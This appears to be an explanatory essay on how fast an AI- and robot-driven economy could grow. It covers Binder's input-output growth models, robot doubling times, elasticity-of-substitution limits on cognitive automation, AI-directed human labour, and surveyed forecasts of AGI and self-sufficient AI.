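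Mining is such a small part of the economy that even these increases barely slow growth. Binder estimates the combined effect of poorer metal ores at about 0.02 a year.

Oil is a more serious problem. Companies have extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and roughly 1,500 billion barrels remain. Building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them. A fivefold economy would need more oil than remains, at least with current technology. Natural gas would last for several doublings and coal for longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

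The alternative is to run industry on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants, which need more equipment for the same energy. At projected 2030 costs, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. Both figures are lower than the main estimate of 0.59, even though they leave out construction delays and the main estimate includes them. The main estimate accounts for energy costs only by doubling the equipment that mines and wells need. So an industry that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly than the main estimate suggests, and Binder's article puts its doubling time closer to two years than to one.

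Even that may be optimistic for solar power. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little to make it reliable. The first four hours add about half a year to the doubling time. If each further four hours added as much, twelve hours of storage would bring the doubling time to about 2.6 years, before any construction delays. Factories could need less storage if they did their most energy-intensive work during the day, but the equipment for that work would then stand idle at night.

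### The first doubling

Today's economy couldn't start growing at these rates straight away because, like the island with too few machines at its power station, it has the wrong mix of buildings and machines. It has plenty of shops, restaurants and houses, but not enough steelworks and machine-tool factories.

Binder begins with a simple model of the change. Each year, investors put a share f of the existing economy's output into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything and grows at rate g. Its capital-output ratio, k, is the value of the equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of yearly output. After t years, the sector's capital equals (f/g)(e^(gt) − 1) times the existing economy's yearly output. Total output has doubled when this reaches k, so

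t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/f)

About 13 per cent of American output currently goes into equipment, buildings and housing, and Binder treats this as a rough upper limit for f. If g is 0.6 and k is 3, close to the current American ratio, then gk/f is 13.8, the logarithm of 14.8 is 2.7, and total output doubles in 4.5 years.

If investors put in only 0.1 per cent of output, doubling would take about twelve and a half years. Investing 130 times less would not triple the wait, because most of the growth comes from the automated sector's own reinvestment. The growth rate has a stronger effect. Halving g to 0.3 while leaving f at 13 per cent would lengthen the wait from 4.5 years to nearly seven.

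Binder's fuller model tracks 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double because they are already a large industry and need so much equipment. Every other industry needs energy, so he uses utilities to measure the growth of the whole economy.

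If factories ran day and night, about half of output went to investment, and new equipment and buildings took half a year to enter service, energy output would double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. Most of the combinations of assumptions he considers plausible give four to five years for the first doubling. With 30 per cent of output going to investment and a one-year delay, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Tearing down unneeded buildings and reusing their parts would save a few months at most, partly because houses contain little that a steelworks could use.

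Binder's timeline starts when robots can already do the work and investors have begun paying for them. So if good enough robots arrived two years after superintelligence, energy output would double about six or seven years after superintelligence. During most of that time, many people might see little change in the supply of goods. Binder expects competition for machinery and builders to make physical goods more expensive at first.

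### Faster methods

So far the factories have used 2017 methods, which companies chose for human workers at human wages. Binder estimates that better methods, using only existing or past technology, would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year. The economy would then double every four to eight months if none of its output went to consumption.

The most convincing saving is to remove what robots don't need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 in a version of the model with more detailed delays. Running every factory as well as the best ones would add a little more.

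Companies could also build equipment that is cheaper and wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a sensible purchase today, but if the economy doubled every year, the machine would be a negligible part of industry for most of its life. Binder discusses this preference for disposable infrastructure with Moorhouse, but he is less sure how far engineers could take it, since each kind of equipment has its own limits.

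His most surprising suggestion is returning to older methods. Since 1947, American manufacturers have replaced workers with machines, which saves wages but requires more equipment for each tonne of steel. As a result, the free-labour growth rate has more than halved. If robots made labour cheap again, some of the old methods would become preferable. Combined with the other changes, this brings the estimate to about 1.7 or 1.8 a year. The return to older methods is also the least reliable part of the calculation, because few products have stayed similar enough since 1947 for their costs to be comparable.

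Entirely new technology might allow much faster growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sketches a solar power system designed to last one year instead of twenty-five. In about ten days, it would produce as much energy as it took to build, including its storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. After accounting for factories and delays, he finds that this energy supply could double every sixteen days. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and the result applies only to energy.

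### How often robots would double

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar ask the narrower question of how quickly the number of robots could double. The most recent doubling took six years. They make two rough estimates of how fast a doubling could happen with today's hardware and abundant AI to run it.

The first estimate starts from American manufacturers' yearly output, which is worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. That ratio suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar think much better management could cut this by a factor of two to four. They also expect the savings from running day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots, and settle on about a year or less.

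The second estimate assumes a robot does six times as much work as a labourer paid $40,000 a year, because it never stops and works as well as the best people. Its work is worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too optimistic. A robot's price includes only a small part of its factory's cost, because the owner expects to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the factory had to pay for itself in one year, its cost per robot would be ten times as high. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. They lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

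The two estimates and Binder's calculation agree quite well, but they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder as one of the people who suggested their first method, which is a much simpler version of Binder's. They end up describing the initial doubling time as a few years, which is more cautious than either estimate.

#### Learning curves

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster. If robots and the equipment that makes them cost half as much to build, the same factories can produce twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. They use learning curves, like the one for solar panels, to estimate how often costs would halve.

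| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| The whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |

For robots, they settle on one to five doublings for each halving of the doubling time. Suppose each halving takes three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continues, the total never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. If each halving takes five doublings, the limit is ten years.

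The number of robots couldn't grow forever. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as companies have built so far. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings. By the end, robots would double in about nine hours if the doubling time halved after every three doublings, or about six days if it halved after every five. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on doubling time, rather than hours, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

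But cheaper production doesn't shorten delays, as Binder shows with a model of a single industry. If equipment produces a times its own value each year, and new equipment takes T years to enter service, the growth rate satisfies

g = a e^(−gT)

If the delay is half a year and *a* is 4, the industry grows at a rate of 1.7 per year. Doubling *a* to 8 raises the growth rate only to 2.4. Even if *a* reached 100, the industry would still need about six weeks to double. To get the doubling time down to days, companies would have to reduce every important delay as well as every cost.

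Learning curves also have to hold for everything that robots need. Davidson and Hadshar warn that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly and become the bottleneck. Energy is one concern, because in their table halving its cost can take as many as ten doublings. Their initial doubling time of a year or more is therefore much better supported than the later ones.

### Chips

Binder's figure for computing depends on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computation would match a human brain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed a hundred times the central figure, a $425,000 server would replace one or two workers instead of 130, and would take more than four years to earn back its price. Data centres would then be one of the largest parts of the economy.

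AI that expensive wouldn't meet Binder's definition of AGI, which requires a competitive cost. So this objection is about when the automated economy could begin. Binder also expects the cost of running AI to keep falling, as it has so far.

The difficulty of making chips is a better reason to doubt his growth rates. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, with mirrors and lasers that few other companies could supply. Chips make up only half a per cent of output, so investors could afford to pay ten times as much for them, but this wouldn't immediately produce more chips if every factory was already full. Binder accepts in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that chips and robots might limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are long and hard to analyse from basic physics.

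### Scarce parts in broad industries

An industry in these tables can contain thousands of products. Precision reducers for robot joints are a tiny part of the machinery industry, so the tables don't show that current reducer production is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

More detailed tables give a higher growth rate for the United States, which rises from 0.54 with 45 industries to 0.61 with 398, because broad categories mix the equipment that growth needs with slower-growing products that it doesn't. This doesn't rule out bottlenecks that the tables are too coarse to show, because the calculation assumes that every supplier has already reached the right size. Shortages of particular parts matter while the economy is still changing, and Binder's model of that period has only 71 industries. Hidden bottlenecks are therefore a bigger concern for his estimate of four to five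 years for the first doubling than for his long-run growth rate.

Some raw materials are just as easy to overlook. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of iridium, a metal used in one type of machine for making hydrogen. The world produces seven or eight tonnes a year, enough for about 20 gigawatts of these machines. Manufacturers could use another type that needs no iridium. They could probably get around most shortages in a similar way, though each alternative takes time to design and build.

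### Who would buy it all

An economy that reinvests all its output doesn't need consumers to buy it. Steelworks sell to machine makers, which sell to companies that build more steelworks. But investors would fund this only if they expected somebody to want the output eventually.

Binder points out that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so it would take years of growth to run out of useful things to make. Governments might also want far more weapons, which would keep demand high even if few people benefited.

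Whether people could pay is less certain. Those who had lost their wages to AI would need income from investments or the state before they could buy much. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raises a problem with interest rates. If automated factories earned 50 per cent a year, banks would have little reason to offer mortgages at 5 per cent, and people who had lost well-paid jobs might be unable to refinance their debts. This wouldn't make a steelworks any slower to reproduce itself, but it could easily lead voters to restrict the building boom.

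Binder expects restrictions to delay the boom but not prevent it, because if one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become far richer within a few years. He may be right about the long run, but a few years of restrictions in the United States and China would still delay the boom substantially, since those countries would probably have the most advanced AI and the best robot factories.

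### The premise of full automation

All these growth rates assume that machines can do essentially all the work in heavy industry. This is less demanding than automating every job. Binder says his result doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters, because steelworks don't need them.

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Binder argues that this implicitly predicts full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology more than economics. That seems broadly right, because if robots could build and repair power stations, mines and machine tools without people, it would be hard to explain why an economy took twenty years to double, except by political choice.

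The calculation doesn't help predict when robots will be able to do that work. Someone could accept every number in Binder's tables whether they expect useful robots within two years of superintelligence or only after twenty.

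## Whether large changes have to wait for robots

Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do nearly all the work in heavy industry. Before then, people would still have to lay the cables and drive the diggers, however good the AI advising them was.

Some work can be done without robots. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results that AI achieved by computation alone. In one, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In another, it found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. A superintelligence could presumably do far more of this, and quickly, because the computers already exist.

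AI could also do damage quickly without robots. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that breaking one essential part of the economy can be very costly, so someone with an AI that was superhuman at software could cause great harm by hacking the financial system.

Increasing production is harder, because a haulage company with perfect software still needs lorries, fuel and drivers. Jones and Tonetti (2026) put software at around 2 per cent of American output in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They calculate that if all of it became infinitely productive, total output would rise by only about 2 per cent, on a middling assumption about how well software can replace other things.

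### A limit on what thinking can add

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, s, to measure how well one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to physical work, and companies respond by using half a per cent more thinking for each hour of physical work, s is 0.5. In a bakery where extra chefs are useless without more ovens, s is zero. In Bara's example, where output is the square root of cognitive work multiplied by physical work, s is 1.

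When s is below 1, cognitive and physical tasks are complements, which means that plenty of one can't make up for a fixed amount of the other. Let c be the share of income that now pays for cognitive work. Let T be the amount of thinking and P the amount of physical work, both equal to 1 today. Output is then

Y = [cT^(−r) + (1 − c)P^(−r)]^(−1/r), where r = (1 − s)/s

As T grows without limit, T^(−r) shrinks to zero and only the physical part remains. If P stays at 1, output can never exceed

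(1 − c)^(−s/(1 − s))

times its original level. If cognitive work has half of all income, unlimited thinking would at most double output when s is 0.5. When s is 0.8, it could raise output sixteenfold.

| s | Limit if cognitive work has a third of income | Limit if it has half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 16 times |
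| 0.9 | 38 times | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The limits rise steeply because the exponent s/(1 − s) grows from 1 when s is 0.5 to 4 when s is 0.8 and 9 when s is 0.9.

The elasticity s also determines how soon extra thinking stops being useful. With c and s both at 0.5, ten times as much thinking raises output 1.8 times, close to the limit of 2. If s is 0.8 and c is the same, a hundred times as much thinking raises output about fivefold, still far below the limit of 16.

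### What economists know about s

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. They cite a review of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and newer papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. But these estimates all measure how easily capital (machines and buildings) can replace labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because the estimates also include the effect of companies switching whole tasks from people to machines.

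Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, address the question about robots more directly. Their model has a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers everything people can do remotely. The most important number here is the elasticity, which measures how easily thinking can replace physical work. But they too take it from a study of capital and labour in manufacturing, so it is largely a guess.

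Some indirect evidence suggests that it's below 1. Computing has become far cheaper since 2000, but by Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies should have bought enough extra computing to raise that share.

Kording and Marinescu also mention that Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time, and that research has been getting less productive for decades even though more people and computers are working on it. Neither is strong evidence of a physical limit. The chatbots were much weaker than today's AI, and research may have become harder because scientists had already made the easier discoveries.

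The value of s might also change. Past estimates come from fairly modest price changes, so they can't show what would happen if thinking became a million times cheaper. Companies might run out of easy ways to save physical work, which would lower s, or they might invent new ones, as they did when video calls replaced some business flights. Kording doesn't expect the physical part to disappear. He told Penn Today that "we kind of need actual stuff" until people move into cyberspace.

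The share c is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all pay goes to cognitive work, which makes cognitive work a third of total output. With s at 0.3, making this work infinitely productive raises output by 18 per cent. Kording and Marinescu point out that 60 per cent of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic, which suggests that c is larger.

Even an 18 per cent gain would be an upheaval for the people who now earn that third. When s is below 1, the share of spending that goes to an input falls towards zero as its supply grows without limit, so nearly all income would go to physical workers and to the owners of machines, buildings and land.

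### A model with an eighty-year wait for robots

Physical work can stay scarce for decades without holding growth down much. Bara's model shows this, although its main subject is wages.

The model builds on Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), which assumes that AI with enough computing power can do every kind of work, including physical work, by controlling machines. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if continued growth requires either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. His possible examples include energy production. Other work, such as arts and crafts, is supplementary, because the economy can grow without more of it. He proves that AI eventually takes over all the bottlenecks, after which output grows as fast as computing power and workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

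Bara changes one assumption, that physical work is no harder to automate than cognitive work. In his version, automating physical work takes vastly more computing, and some of it may be impossible to automate. As long as people have to do the physical work, they keep a fixed share of income, which is half in his example.

In his example, physical work is automated 80 years after cognitive work. During those 80 years, output grows at half the rate of computing, or about 10 per cent a year, even though the amount of physical work never increases. Output doubles every seven years and ends up about 3,000 times as large. People in that economy would see enormous changes long before robots arrived.

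This result depends on s being 1, which Bara chose as an illustration. If s were 0.5, output could at most double in the same 80 years. So two people could agree on when robots will arrive and still disagree about whether the economy has to wait for them.

### Weak links

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that beliefs about bottlenecks largely explain why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do. Jones and Tonetti call these bottlenecks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

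In Jones and Tonetti's model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, and either a person or a machine can do each one. Companies automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper. The main benefit comes later, because machines keep improving much faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American business as a whole, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers since 1950.

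They also ask what would have happened if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950 but their machines had kept improving. At least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because the tasks that people still did would have limited the gains from better machines. That figure depends partly on their choice of s, and it falls to 57 per cent when s is 0.1.

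Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in two ways:

- **AI continues past trends.** Machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, and economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075.
- **AI breaks with the past.** The whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth keeps accelerating until the equations give infinite income around 2060.

Both simulations use the same elasticity. Their results differ because of how fast machines improve, so weak links alone don't imply slow growth. Superintelligence would be much more like the second case, at least for cognitive tasks. In Jones's example of a weak link, a computer can do a calculation instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do. A superintelligence could make that decision too. The remaining weak links would mostly be physical, or jobs that people wanted a human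 to do.

The forecasts are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks that companies had automated by asking ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and workers would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In January 2026, they forecast that growth would reach at least 5 per cent a year within 75 years in every scenario. In their March draft, growth was much slower in one scenario and far faster in the other.

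Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) responds to a talk by Jones. The fastest scenario it discusses reaches growth of 13 per cent by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30 per cent, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. For physical tasks, this disagreement is about when capable robots will arrive.

Everyday life so far fits the economists' view. The economist Noah Smith, who thinks AGI has already arrived, observes in his newsletter Noahpinion that people still commute, sit at computers and scroll on their phones much as before. But very capable AI is so new that slow adoption would explain this just as well as a lack of robots.

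### People working under AI direction

The limits in the table are for a fixed amount of physical work. Davidson and Hadshar argue in their Forethought note that AI could greatly increase that amount without robots by directing human workers.

A trainee electrician, for example, might wear a phone on her chest with its camera facing out. The AI looks at the fuse box, tells her which breaker to switch off and checks her tester's reading before she touches a wire. When the cable for her next job doesn't arrive, it sends her to a different house. It also learns the fastest way to do the job from thousands of other electricians.

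Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better organisations and two for additional manual workers, then round the result from twelve to ten.

The factor of two for individual workers has the best support. Studies within companies find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. An AI could teach everyone the best workers' methods, and perhaps find better ones. But instructions through an earpiece can't give anyone stronger arms or steadier hands, and on an assembly line a faster worker still has to wait for the line. Davidson and Hadshar also cite the range of American labourers' pay, $13 to $26 an hour, but this is weaker evidence because pay also depends on where people live and how unpleasant the job is.

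The factor of three comes from top companies, which are about three times as productive as the average company. Part of that difference comes from good management, which AI could copy everywhere. A superintelligent planner could schedule deliveries, order spare parts before a machine broke and stop two crews from digging up the same road. But top companies may also have better machines or charge higher prices, and AI management wouldn't give every company those advantages. If top companies also employ better workers, the first factor already includes some of this gain.

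The last factor assumes that people who lose desk jobs move into manual work. Binder expects something similar during an investment boom, and in Kording and Marinescu's model, automating remote work usually pushes people into physical jobs. Instructions from AI would help, because a former accountant could start on simple wiring without years of training.

But twice as many workers won't produce twice as much if they have to share the same tools. Suppose cognitive work, physical work, and machines and buildings each have a third of income, and s is 0.3. If thinking becomes unlimited and the number of manual workers doubles, output rises by about 48 per cent. That is far more than the 18 per cent from unlimited thinking alone, but output still doesn't double. Night shifts would solve part of the problem, since many factories and diggers now stand idle at night.

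If each of the three factors were only 1.5, physical output would grow by a factor of about 3.4 instead of ten. This seems a more reasonable guess for the first several years, though it might still be too high for energy-intensive industries. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double from today's level, even during an investment boom in robots and automated factories. Ten times as much construction would also need far more steel and cement, unless AI found ways to build with less.

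People might refuse to work this way, as Lee hopes. But many warehouse workers already follow instructions given through headsets about which shelf to go to and what to pick up, and high wages would probably persuade many more. A government could also restrict constant filming at work, which would leave the AI without much of the visual information it needs.

AI-directed labour gives a one-off gain, since people can only work so efficiently. But it could still bring robots much sooner, because the same workers could build the first robot factories. If AI direction let a country build factories three times as fast, the robots that replaced those workers would arrive earlier.

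### The last 1 per cent of a job

Even after robots become good, people may have to do the parts of jobs that robots can't. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee gives the examples of replacing fibre-optic cables on telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. In a factory, for instance, a simple robot may do most of a task as long as somebody brings it the box of parts.

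Binder replies that if one task in 20 still needs people, freed workers can move to it and production can grow twentyfold. He thinks engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

His arithmetic works even if tasks can't replace one another at all (s = 0). Unlimited machines for 19 of the 20 tasks then add nothing by themselves, but moving everybody to the last task provides 20 times as much of it. By the same reasoning, Lee's 1 per cent would leave room for a hundredfold increase.

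Jones and Tonetti calculate the limit on output if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95 per cent of costs and the amount of work on the rest stays fixed. The limit is 20^(s/(1 − s)) times today's output, or about 3.6 times when s is 0.3. If labour were the only input to the remaining tasks and every freed worker moved to them, the limit would be 20 times as high, or about 72 times today's output.

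Lee's better objection is that a person needed for a small part of the work at a mine in Chile can't spend the rest of the day on a telephone pole in Virginia. Suppose a remote mine employs 100 people and robots take over 99 per cent of their work. The remaining work would fill only one job, but it might require five trades, with one person from each trade on each of three shifts. The mine would then need 15 people, so each would support less than seven times as much production as before, rather than a hundred times.

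AI guidance would help here as well. If it let one general worker on each shift do all five trades, the mine would need three people, and each would support 33 times as much production. Robots that people or AI could operate remotely would reduce the number further.

Binder's reply assumes that machines already do 19 out of 20 tasks, including most of the physical ones, so it doesn't apply to the years before capable robots. If half of all workers did cognitive work and half did physical work, and AI took over only the cognitive work, moving everyone to physical jobs would only double the physical work done. His argument is a good reason to think large changes don't have to wait for perfect robots, but it doesn't show that the economy could grow twentyfold with hardly any robots.

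Lee and Binder are also answering different questions. Lee was discussing self-sufficient AI, which would fail if even a few essential tasks still needed people. But an economy with billions of people can grow a great deal while some of them still do physical work, such as climbing telephone poles.

### Discoveries and experiments

The limits in the table leave out discoveries, which can get more out of the same physical work. After Indian farmers began planting new dwarf varieties of wheat in the 1960s, the country's wheat harvest nearly doubled in about six years. The farmers needed more fertiliser and water, but they didn't need robots. A superintelligence that made many such discoveries could raise output well above those limits.

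But plant breeders had spent years growing and crossing the wheat before farmers could use it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the effect of automating research without automating production as uncertain. Growth may accelerate if many AIs can usefully do research at the same time, but it may not if another part of the research process, such as running experiments, holds them back.

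The need for physical experiments holds AI back far more in some fields than in others. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a programmer can test new software in seconds, but a chemist has to wait for a reaction. Finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years means following patients for five years, even if thousands of AIs could design the trial in an afternoon.

Superintelligent AIs could choose better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If better predictions raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many new medicines, though each would still take years to reach patients.

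Some experiments also need equipment that doesn't exist yet. Davidson and Hadshar expect that some technologies might not advance faster until industry starts growing rapidly, because researchers would first need much more physical infrastructure. For those technologies, a shortage of robots would delay the discoveries as well as the products.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for researchers to work out these delays one technology at a time. It quotes Cotra's forecast that AI would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs gets to work. People have thought hard about how capable such AIs might be, Epoch AI argues, but very little about how difficult the technologies are. It proposes three steps:

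1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, for example how many copies are running, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop it, or what resources they would need.

Suppose a million AIs as good as the best human chemists want to develop a better car battery, and they control no robots but can direct the technicians in existing laboratories. They could propose thousands of recipes in a day, and the technicians could make hundreds of them at once. Charging and draining a cell 1,000 times, at an hour each way, takes 12 weeks. If the AIs need five sets of recipes, each based on the results of the last, they would have the battery in about 14 months. Robots could test more cells at once, but each cell would still need 12 weeks. Showing that the battery lasts 15 years in a car would take longer, unless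 heating the cells aged them in the same way as years of use would.

Such estimates can be useful long before anyone builds the technology. Epoch AI notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. It admits that it picked successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky also only showed that such rockets were possible, and a calculation like his wouldn't have shown how many would explode before one reached space.

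Nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would think of, but Epoch AI argues that if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The smarter AIs might also develop technologies that the expert-level ones couldn't in that time, for example by finding designs that need fewer experiments.

Genewein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, caution that superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or rearrange matter with tiny robots. Molecular nanotechnology matters especially here because machines that could build almost anything from small parts might make ordinary robots unnecessary. Epoch AI can think of only one public estimate of the kind it wants, Binder's design for solar power, so Cotra's figure of a year or two for nanotechnology still has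 no detailed calculation behind it.

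## What a long gap between capable AI and capable robots would mean

If capable robots arrived long after superintelligence, people would spend years alongside AI that could outthink them but still depended on them for physical work, such as repairing its power stations. Published forecasts give only a rough idea of how long this might last, because many give a date for "AGI" without separating mental work from physical work.

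### How definitions move the dates

Some forecasts leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

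Metaculus has two questions about AGI. One is about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass tests of language and reasoning and learn a video game. The other is about "general" AI, which has to pass a robotics test and score highly in general knowledge and programming, according to Longterm Wiki. A third Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, is about a single physical job, but only 19 people had answered it by June.

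Other surveys combine mental and physical work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and, separately, when every occupation would be fully automated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers, forecast when machines would do every task, apparently including robotics, better and more cheaply than human workers.

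The Metaculus dates below are from mid-2026.

| Forecasters | What machines have to do | Physical work | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Pass the "weakly general" tests | None | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | Build a personal computer unaided | One job | August 2030 |
| Metaculus | Pass the "general" tests | One test | November 2030 |
| Epoch AI's 421 respondents | Every task | Apparently included | 2030 |
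| AI researchers in 2023 | Every task | Included | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Nearly all non-physical professional work | None | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Every occupation | Included | 2116 |

The two Metaculus AGI dates are about three years apart, but part of that gap is due to the harder mental tests. The robotics test is also narrow, requiring only that a robot assemble a model car from instructions. A robot that could do this might still be useless on a building site.

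Metaculus forecasters also expect the first superintelligence to arrive 28 months after weakly general AI, according to their median estimate. That would mean early 2030, about ten months before an AI is forecast to pass the tests that include the model car. Adding medians from different questions is crude, though, and the range around the 28-month estimate runs from eight months to nearly ten years.

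Forecasts seem to depend even more on who makes them than on whether they include physical work. The institute's experts expect AI to master non-physical work twenty years after Metaculus expects an AI that can also build the model car. Some of this difference arises because outperforming good professionals in every office occupation, as the institute requires, is much harder than passing Metaculus's few tests.

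The "every task" and "every occupation" questions both include physical work, so the 69 years between their answers is not evidence of a long wait for robots. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats both questions as asking when automation becomes feasible. The answers should then be close, because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. AI Impacts combines them into a 20 per cent chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

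These dates also change quickly. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters, and all those who revised their forecasts between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. If only the date for cognitive work moves earlier, the expected gap gets longer. But forecasters are fairly optimistic about robots too. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, 112 forecasters give a 74 per cent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030. Such a robot could still be too slow or fragile to replace many workers.

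### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a different definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple a forecast of a few years. She prefers a milestone people can picture. In January 2026, she defined AI as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

To do that, AI would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, build data centres, and replace everything that wore out. The ability to do all this wouldn't be enough if companies hadn't put it to use. If people were still maintaining the power stations when they died, the grid might fail before the AI could build robots.

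Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's median estimate covers more than the time needed to build robots. He allows 10 to 20 years for making many copies of a humanlike prototype, which would leave 30 to 40 years for inventing the prototype and automating the last few tasks.

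Cotra expects progress to come through AI research. Planned Obsolescence describes three thresholds that an industry could cross:

- **Adequacy:** machines could produce something, however little, without any people.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing all its people.
- **Supremacy:** the industry would produce more without people, who have become a hindrance, as they already are to chess computers.

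She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. That AI could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. The chips, factories and power stations that AI runs on would then reach the same thresholds, mainly as companies used AI in more places and built enough machines for it to operate.

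Most of the disagreement is about that last stage, which Lee expects to be slow and expensive. Cotra doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology is ready. Her view is plausible for chip designers, who already automate as much as they can. It is less convincing for mines and electricity grids, though she suggests that AI companies could take over slow suppliers' work.

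### How many people AI would still need

Cotra also asks Lee about a weaker milestone, in which an AI population directs a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. She imagines them filling gaps left by millions of robots. Lee thinks the AIs would need far more people. He first suggests tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether the number would be millions or hundreds of millions.

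The remaining jobs would be scattered around the world, which supports Lee's view. If AI depended on 20,000 mines, factories, ports and power stations, and each needed just five people, it would need 100,000 people in total. For AI to need only a few thousand, nearly all those sites would have to run with nobody present, or AI would have to replace some of them with simpler ways of making the same things.

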